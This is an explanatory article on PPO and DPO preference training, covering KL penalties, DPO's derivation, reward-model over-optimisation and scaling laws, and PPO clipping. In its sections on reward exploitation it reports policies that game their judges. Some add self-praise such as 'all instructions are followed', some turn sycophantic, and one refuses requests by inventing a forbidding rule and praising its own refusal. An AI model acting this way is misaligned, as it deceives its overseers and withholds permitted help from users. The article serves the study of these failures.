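# Policy drift in PPO and saturation in DPO: reward exploitation, instability and KL divergence

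## What do PPO and DPO optimise, and where does KL divergence enter?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two methods for training a language model on human preferences. Both come late in training. A developer first trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text, then trains it on example answers that people wrote, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model follows instructions, but some of its answers are still unhelpful, misleading or unsafe, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is rarely one correct answer to imitate. Preference training uses people's comparisons between answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

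PPO uses the comparisons indirectly. A second model learns from them to score answers, the language model writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This pipeline is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler route, which fits the language model directly to a fixed set of compared answers. According to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, many groups were then struggling to reproduce the RLHF pipeline in open source. Researchers did not find the right data and settings for DPO until the autumn of 2023, when models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 led to a wave of research.

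PPO is commonly said to drift and become unstable as it exploits errors in the scoring model, while DPO is said to converge quickly and then stop improving. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is relevant to both problems because both methods start from an objective that uses it to keep the model near its starting point.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

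The policy, π, is the language model being trained, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, usually the supervised fine-tuned model.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The pair records only this choice, so the scoring model can only infer from other pairs whether the annotator valued the name, the caveat or the greater length.

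To turn choices into scores, both methods usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r(x, y) and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of four points raises it to 98%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Adding the same amount to every answer's score for a given prompt leaves them unchanged, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of a score. The derivation of DPO depends on this fact.

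The model simplifies preferences by putting all annotators on one scale, although they differ in expertise, attention and values. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) notes that the model also excludes circular preferences, in which people favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers commonly take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the network to minimise the average of

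−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

over the preference pairs. The loss falls as the reward model puts preferred answers further above rejected ones. Its score is the proxy reward, and the quality that the score stands for is the true reward. The two can part company, most easily on answers unlike any in the comparison data, where no human judgement has corrected the score.

### Reward minus a KL penalty

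With a reward model in hand, the obvious step would be to make its average score as high as possible. RLHF instead maximises the score minus a penalty for distance from the reference policy:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The average E runs over prompts and over answers that the policy itself generates. The coefficient β, a positive number, sets the price of moving away. For a given prompt, the KL divergence is

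KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under that policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At a KL of 1 nat, a typical answer from the trained policy is about 2.7 times as probable under that policy as under the reference. Published results report KL either per answer or per token. The per-answer figure is much larger for the same model, because an answer's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.

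KL divergence also depends on the direction of the comparison. The formula above is reverse KL, which averages over the trained policy's answers; forward KL averages over the reference policy's answers. Song and colleagues stress that measuring reverse KL therefore requires fresh answers from the policy in training, whereas forward KL can be measured with old answers from the reference policy. RLHF penalises reverse KL, and in papers on preference training, "KL" without a qualifier usually means reverse KL.

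*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, gives several reasons for the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the output varied and stops the policy from leaving the region where the reward model is valid. In the paper's style tasks, human raters judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the reference, not how good its answers are. A policy moves away from the reference whether it learns to give better answers or worse ones, and "drift" here covers both.

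### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra produce it. For a single prompt, the aim is to choose π so as to maximise

Σ_y π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

Σ_y π(y) · [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ] = Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) ) )

The product π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all answers. Let Z be its actual sum, and define

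π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise then equals KL( π ‖ π_opt ) − log Z. Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_opt. The best policy's probability for each answer is therefore the reference probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

To see how a mistaken score affects the formula's result, suppose the reference policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the reward model scores them 1, 0 and 5. The scores for A and B are correct, but C should score 0.

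| Policy | A | B | C | KL from reference (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 57.4% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 40.8% | 14.7% | 44.5% | 1.43 | 2.63 | 0.41 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 4.43 | 4.92 | 0.02 |

At β = 2 the policy improves by shifting probability from B to the better answer A, while C stays rare despite its inflated score. Halving β to 1 raises C to 44.5%, because the odds of C against A grow by a factor of e^(4/β), which is about 7 at β = 2 and about 55 at β = 1. The average proxy reward increases with each row of the table, while the true reward rises and then falls. Reward exploitation means raising the proxy reward through its errors, and over-optimisation is the stage at which more optimisation lowers true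 quality. Both occur here even though every row is the exact solution of its objective, so neither instability nor a faulty step is the cause.

The KL column alone is not enough to detect the problem. If the score of 5 were correct, the policy at β = 1 would be a great improvement on the reference, but its KL would still be 1.43 nats. Forward KL for the same policy is lower, at 0.65 nats, because the reference policy almost never produces the answer whose probability has changed most.

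### How PPO approaches the optimum

For a real language model nobody can compute π_opt directly. Z is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different answers of 100 tokens. PPO improves the policy step by step from samples instead, in a loop:

1. Generate. The current policy answers a batch of prompts. Training on answers that the current policy has just produced makes PPO an on-policy method.
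2. Score. The reward model scores each answer, and the training code subtracts β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). The average of that log-ratio is the KL divergence from the reference policy.
3. Estimate advantages. An advantage is the amount by which a result beats expectation. The expectation comes from a value model, a further network that learns during training to predict the reward.
4. Update. Gradient steps raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower that of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move far from the policy that generated the batch. The loop then begins again with the updated policy.

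The procedure uses four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps a PPO-style clipped update but replaces the value model with the average score of several answers to the same prompt. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the KL penalty as optional in GRPO.

This loop involves two distances that people often confuse. The first is between the new policy and the policy just before the update, and it measures the size of a single step. PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation, set an explicit limit on the KL divergence between those two policies. PPO substitutes clipping, which takes less computation. The second distance is between the new policy and the reference policy, and it measures the total drift since training began. The β penalty discourages this drift.

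Limiting the size of each update does not limit the total drift. If each update multiplies the probability of an answer by only 1.2, then 25 updates in the same direction multiply it by about 95, which is enough to raise answer C from 1% to 95%.

*Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026), which adds clipping to a DPO-like loss, treats clipping as a local limit and the KL penalty as mainly a way to reduce "global drift". *OR Else* (2026) instead uses "policy drift" to mean the average absolute log-ratio between the current policy and the policy that generated the current batch. This value can be low even when the current policy is far from the reference policy.

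### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the same closed-form solution and reads it backwards. The formula for π_opt gives the best policy for a known reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a known policy is best:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term looks fatal, since Z(x) is the sum that nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Subtraction cancels it:

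r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β · [ log( π_opt(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π_opt(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ]

The quantity in square brackets is the margin, Δ. It measures how much more the policy favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, in log-probability, than the reference policy does. The identity holds for the numbers in the table. At β = 2, the log of the ratio of A's probability to B's is 0.52, compared with 0.02 under the reference policy. The margin is therefore 0.50, and multiplying it by β gives 1, the difference between the two scores.

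In the last step, Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training in place of π_opt and insert the result into the loss that would otherwise train a reward model:

DPO loss = −log σ( β · Δ ), averaged over the preference pairs

Minimising this loss fits a reward model and a policy at once, because the policy's log-ratios to the reference serve as the scores. Training needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to answers in a fixed dataset, which makes standard DPO an offline method. Training doesn't require the policy to generate answers or use a value model, and it resembles ordinary supervised learning.

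The coefficient β has a slightly different role in DPO, where it sets the margin that corresponds to a given strength of preference. If people choose y⁺ over y⁻ 73% of the time, the difference in reward is 1 and the best margin is 1/β. This margin is 2 nats at β = 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, and 10 nats at their default of β = 0.1. As in PPO, the optimal policy is therefore further from the reference policy when β is smaller. PPO estimates the KL divergence from the reference policy on every batch and penalises it. DPO uses the KL term only to derive its loss, which contains no average over the policy's own answers, so training never measures the divergence.

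### The same optimum on paper, different policies in practice

Both methods come from the same objective. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the two methods reach the same policy given unlimited preference data, exact optimisation, a reward model able to represent the true reward and a policy able to represent the optimum. They also show that RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy is too limited, and that DPO does at least as well as RLHF when only the reward model is too limited. When both are too limited, neither method has a consistent advantage. Reward models and policies commonly differ in capacity. InstructGPT, for example, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

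The data must also cover the possible answers. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the DPO problem has a unique solution when every answer has some chance of being picked for comparison. No real dataset comes close to covering every answer. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs the reference policy to cover every policy that training might reach, while for an on-policy method it is enough to cover those within a limited KL of the reference. They derive this difference from the fact that PPO controls KL directly on fresh answers.

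Coverage alone does not guarantee the equivalence. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small counterexample. Three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the starting policy gives each the same probability. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, which can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's. Most of the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. To fit them, DPO raises the first answer's probability, which lowers that of the second, the best of the three. Even with a large β and unlimited, correctly generated preferences, average reward ends below its starting level. Language models have billions of parameters, but they too share them across a far larger number of possible answers.

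*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that DPO matches RLHF only if the optimal policy ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one, which fails when the reference policy disfavours the preferred answer strongly enough. In the table, for example, if C's score of 5 were correct, people would almost always prefer C to A, yet the optimum at β = 2 gives A 57.4% and C 8.5%. Such cases do occur, but they weaken the equivalence less than the paper claims. Z cancels whichever answer the optimum ranks first, and with ideal data the DPO loss has its minimum at the same optimum as RLHF. The example does show that this shared optimum can contradict human preferences when β is high and the reference policy is poor.

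Even where PPO and DPO aim for the same policy, they approach it differently. In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training gradients pointed towards the answers that the finished model would give. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO's gradients did so throughout training, while PPO's were mostly unrelated to the final answers and sometimes slightly opposed to them. PPO's target moved as the policy explored, whereas DPO's was stable.

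PPO is commonly said to drift and DPO to saturate. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls PPO "notoriously unstable" and adds that a policy can exploit the reward model until true performance falls. Rafailov and colleagues report that their DPO dialogue model reached its best performance relatively quickly. DPO saturates when the gradient on the training pairs becomes too small to change the policy much. A run in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which used a length-normalised form of DPO, shows what looks like saturation. Late in training, the KL from the reference policy levelled off at about 0.08 nats per token while the margin kept growing from about 5 to about 7. That KL figure covers only a fixed set of correct answers to one task, and the paper warns that drift on other tasks may be larger.

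Either half of the description could be wrong. PPO's instability may have sources other than errors in the reward model, and the probabilities a DPO policy assigns to answers outside its dataset may keep changing after its progress on the training pairs has slowed. Rafailov and colleagues left the second possibility open in 2023, when they asked whether a slight late decline in their DPO model's performance was over-optimisation.

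## Why does PPO learn to exploit the reward model?

PPO trains on answers that the policy has just written, so a wrong score from the reward model affects training only if the policy writes the answer in question. If that happens even once in a hundred attempts, the wrong score can redirect the whole run.

### How an overrated answer spreads

In the three-answer example above, the reference policy gives answer C a probability of 1%, and the reward model scores it 5 when the correct score is 0. If PPO samples 500 answers to that prompt, about five are C. The average score is 0.55, so C has an advantage of 4.45, while A, the best answer, has an advantage of only 0.45. The update makes both more likely, but it strengthens C far more. The next batch therefore contains more copies of C, which receive the same inflated score and raise C's probability further.

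Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every answer by e^(0.02 × score) and rescales the results to sum to one. No single update raises C's probability by more than about 10%, yet it grows from 1% to 8.5% after 25 updates, 44.5% after 50 and 98.1% after 100. The resulting policies are the same as those in the earlier table for β = 2, 1 and 0.5, so the average true reward again rises and then falls. In this idealised case, stopping an unpenalised run early produces the same policy as adding a KL penalty.

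In practice, a model rarely writes the same long answer twice, but an update that favours one answer also makes similar answers more likely. Features that many answers share, such as an extra paragraph or a confident tone, therefore spread. Each update also brings in more examples of bad answers that the reward model overrates, while good answers that it underrates become rarer in the training data because the policy gives them less often.

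A reward model can mislead even if its errors average zero, because searching for high scores picks out answers whose scores are too high. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger reward model's score, the "gold" reward, stood for true quality. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the winner among 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the winner was about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34.

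### Unfamiliar answers and built-in biases

Reward models overrate answers for two main reasons. The first is that the answers differ from those they were trained on. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers written by people or earlier models, and as PPO changes the policy, its answers resemble those less and less. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even past the point where the extra text adds nothing. In other experiments, they saw optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. Lambert's textbook chapter on over-optimisation also describes policies repeating rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

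The other cause is a systematic bias that already distorts scores on ordinary answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured one in a reward model for summaries of Reddit posts. They asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the improved versions higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the improvement made the summary shorter, however, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The policies trained with PPO did learn to write longer summaries. Among models with 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the PPO policies' advantage over supervised models.

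The two causes require different data. Fresh comparisons between the current policy's answers can correct errors on unfamiliar text. They don't correct a bias that the annotators share, because a reward model that reproduces their choices perfectly will also reproduce the bias. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that it affirmed a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". Lambert observes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive. He also distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised policy can earn high scores even on new prompts, because the reward model measures the wrong thing.

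Some errors do little or no damage. If a reward model adds the same constant to every score, its rankings stay correct, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, and optimisation against it is harmless. Random noise wastes effort but does not turn improvement into decline. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

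Var(true reward) / ( Var(true reward) + Var(noise) )

points of true reward. With equal variances, half of every gain is real, however far the optimisation goes. The gold reward in their experiments eventually fell, so noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation. They attribute the fall mainly to unfamiliar answers, on which the proxy and gold rewards are less closely related.

### The curve with human judges

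Stiennon and colleagues also measured the decline with human judges. They trained several policies with PPO against one reward model, varying β, and asked annotators to compare each policy's summaries with those the posts' authors had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people's preference for them fell increasingly short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

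The same team used best-of-n sampling to optimise ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models. Over-optimisation is therefore not limited to neural reward models, and a better proxy delays it.

Human comparisons are too expensive for tracing such curves in detail, so later researchers looked for substitutes. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's scores no longer carried over to the second model's scores. This check needs no new labels, but it can miss biases that both halves share.

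### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once with PPO and once with best-of-n sampling, and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards. The PPO runs had no KL penalty except in one experiment.

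The proxy reward kept climbing while the gold reward rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold reward, R, measured from the starting policy's average:

PPO: R = d · ( a − b log d )

Best-of-n: R = d · ( a − b d )

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants a and b are fitted separately for each formula. A larger a means a larger initial gain, and a larger b means that exploitation cancels the gain sooner.

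The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula has weaker support. It implies an infinitely steep rise at the starting point, so the researchers doubt that it holds there, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later fitted the PPO formula to DPO in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

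### Where the true reward peaks

Setting the slope of the PPO formula to zero gives the peak:

a − b log d − b = 0, so d* = exp( a/b − 1 )

The KL at the peak is d*², and the gold reward there is b · d*. The gain falls back to zero when log d = a/b. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.4, then d* = e^1.5, or about 4.5, so the gold reward peaks at a KL of about 20 nats and returns to its starting level at about 148 nats.

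| KL from the reference policy (nats) | 1 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 148 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 0.00 | −0.84 |

More than half of the possible gain arrives within the first nat, and the top of the curve is broad. Dividing the formula by its peak value removes a and b altogether:

R / R* = s · ( 1 − log s ), where s = d / d*

Under this law, a run that stops at half the ideal KL gives up about 5% of the possible gain, and a run that goes to twice the ideal KL gives up about 8%. The entire gain is gone at e² (about 7.4) times the ideal KL. A developer has considerable room for error around the peak but has to know roughly where it is.

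The peak's position depends heavily on the reward model, so no single number of nats is a safe limit for every run. In the PPO runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for every size of reward model, but b decreased smoothly as reward models grew. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 in the example moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises the maximum gain from 1.79 to 2.24.

More preference data helped too, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same 2,000 four times made no difference. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They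 optimised by best-of-n sampling or by reweighting sampled answers, without training a policy. They found that the highest attainable gold reward grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On that fit, matching the gain from raising M from 600 to 300,000 would require a further increase to about 1.2 billion. A plain logarithm, which fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, gives 150 million instead.

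The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. They compared only two policy sizes, so this is a weak basis for predictions about much larger models.

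Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the effect of training a new reward model on fresh data partway through a run. If k rounds of training each cover an equal share of the distance d, and a and b stay constant, the final gold reward rises by b · d · log k. This is an extrapolation, and they expect it to fail when the rounds are too short.

The gold reward also has limits. When the riddle experiment reached 30,000 samples, the winning answer was about a pothole. The gold reward model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge's 0.48. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that two reward models may share errors. Both could make over-optimisation look milder than it is.

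### What a KL penalty changed

Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps, which suggests that successive updates push the policy in a consistent direction. For small changes, KL is proportional to the square of the distance that the policy's parameters have moved, and steps in one direction add up. If the steps went in random directions, they would partly cancel, and KL would grow only in proportion to their number. If KL kept growing with the square of the number of steps and the PPO formula held, a run whose true reward peaked after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700.

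The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows so slowly that choosing among 60,000 answers gives only about 10 nats. PPO needed much more KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more similar, although PPO reached a higher peak. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare amounts of optimisation across methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without affecting quality, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little KL.

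In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several strengths of KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, whatever the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty just made the run settle at a lower KL. The penalty therefore had the same effect as early stopping, as in the idealised example, where the two are mathematically identical.

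The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL without measurably improving the gold reward, so it widened the gap between them. Lambert, by contrast, writes in his textbook that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL. Gao and colleagues mostly used PPO's default hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training) and warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to them. They also could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. Their experiment shows that a KL penalty can fail to improve the trade-off, but not that it always does.

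### Newer reward models and model judges

Developers now often use a language model as the judge and train with GRPO instead of PPO. Like PPO, GRPO samples from the current policy and reinforces whatever scores well. PPO still over-optimises newer reward models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports PPO runs in which an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. Over-optimisation began earlier when the proxy reward model was trained on less data and was less accurate.

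A judge model can be exploited even when it is given the correct answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) used a variant of GRPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge was given the correct solution to each problem, but the true reward still collapsed during training.

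Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to observing the loop directly. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. One model checked the criteria during training, and three stronger models from different companies checked them again afterwards. At intervals of 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the policy had newly gained credit for and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. False credit became a growing part of what the policy was learning, though part of the increase may be because fewer real improvements were left to make.

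The medical policy was also tested on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still rising at the end of the run, and the share of false credit on medical questions stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter one, which extends Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size.

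The stronger judge removed the decline on HealthBench but did not fix the rubrics. When judges saw the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's. The trained policy's answers were more complete, because the criteria mostly rewarded including particular content, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. As with the length problem, the reward itself is biased, and a more careful judge applies that bias more faithfully.

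Model judges can also be persuaded, unlike scoring formulas such as ROUGE. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a project on instruction following, the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave it spuriously high rewards. The developers solved the problem in their experiments by retraining the judge and adding two criteria to check for such tricks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, sycophancy and verbosity among the known exploits in rubric-based training.

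Gao and colleagues expected their policies to be too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and cautioned that their laws might break down for policies that could. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. They repeated the gold-model design with GRPO, using GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and smaller Qwen3 models as training judges. When the training judges gave a score without reasoning first, every policy eventually showed the familiar rise and fall in gold score. Larger training judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but a KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

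When the training judges reasoned before scoring, the gold score kept rising, and it rose quickly after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps, but the answers were useless. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse the request, invent a rule that forbade it and praise its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them followed this pattern. The gold judge accepted the pattern even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against it. As the judge on a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. A gold score that never falls is therefore weak evidence that a policy is still improving, because the policy may be exploiting the gold judge too.

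With modern judges, quality thus still rises and then falls when the training judge is weak, but the fall is not inevitable. A stronger judge can delay it past the end of the run, and a gold judge that mistakenly gives high scores to exploitative outputs can hide it. These recent experiments report quality by training step rather than by KL, so they support the general shape of the curve but do not test Gao and colleagues' formula.

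A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how the policies it trains will turn out. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured each training judge's agreement with the gold judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and its policies collapsed. A 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9, and its policies reached very high gold scores, though by deceit. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar mismatch in creative writing. Judges with reasoning were more accurate on the fixed test at every size, but policies trained by judges without reasoning reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings. One policy trained by a judge with reasoning peaked at a gold rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. These policies were trained with an online form of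 DPO, in which a judge compares pairs of new answers from the current policy, so the exploitation loop does not require PPO or GRPO.

The two studies appear to disagree about whether reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. The first study's successful reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, and the usual collapse returned when Liu, Yu and colleagues left out that stage. The second study's reasoning judges had no such stage, and its gold judge gave verdicts without reasoning. In both studies, the better training judge worked more like the gold judge, so the results may be due more to that resemblance than to reasoning.

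## What else makes PPO training unstable?

A PPO-style run can fail even when the reward is correct. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems with checkable answers, so there was no reward model to exploit. The model already solved each problem in 20% to 80% of 40 attempts, so a sound algorithm should bring its accuracy close to 100%. Their GRPO runs peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed.

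Instability here means spikes in the loss or gradient, a collapse in reward, or results that change greatly with small changes in settings. Exploitation can occur while training looks stable. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese dialogue model with a standard version of PPO. The loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found a matching improvement in the answers. The policy had settled into patterns that earned abnormally high scores, and its answers had become longer and more predictable. The researchers called this both instability and "pattern collapse". Some other early complaints about unstable PPO may also have been about exploitation.

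### What clipping limits

PPO's main safeguard against large updates is its clipped objective. For each token in a generated answer, let ρ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Let A be the token's advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside a set range with the nearest limit. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

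If the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability improves the objective until ρ reaches 1.2. Above 1.2 the objective is flat, so the token contributes no gradient. If updates for other tokens have pushed ρ below 0.8, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still raises the token's probability.

If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective until ρ falls to 0.8, and below that the gradient is zero. If ρ is above 1.2, the gradient still pushes the probability down. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to continue a change past the clipping range, but the policy can still correct a change in the wrong direction.

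Clipping does not put a hard limit on the probability ratio ρ. At the first gradient step on a new batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, however large the step. Later steps can push a clipped token's ratio further outside the clipping range, because all tokens share the same parameters and the optimiser's momentum carries earlier changes forward. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, found ratios above 4 on almost all of their benchmark tasks, which did not involve language models. In a million samples, the conditions for such an outward push held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task.

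Clipping doesn't bound the KL divergence between the old and new policies either, because it applies only to the sampled token's probability ratio. Suppose the old policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains the first. An update could leave that token at 0.5, raise the second to almost 0.5 and cut the third to one in a million. The sampled token's ratio would be 1, but the KL divergence, averaged over the old policy's tokens, would be 2.3 nats. The divergence grows without limit as the third token's probability approaches zero.

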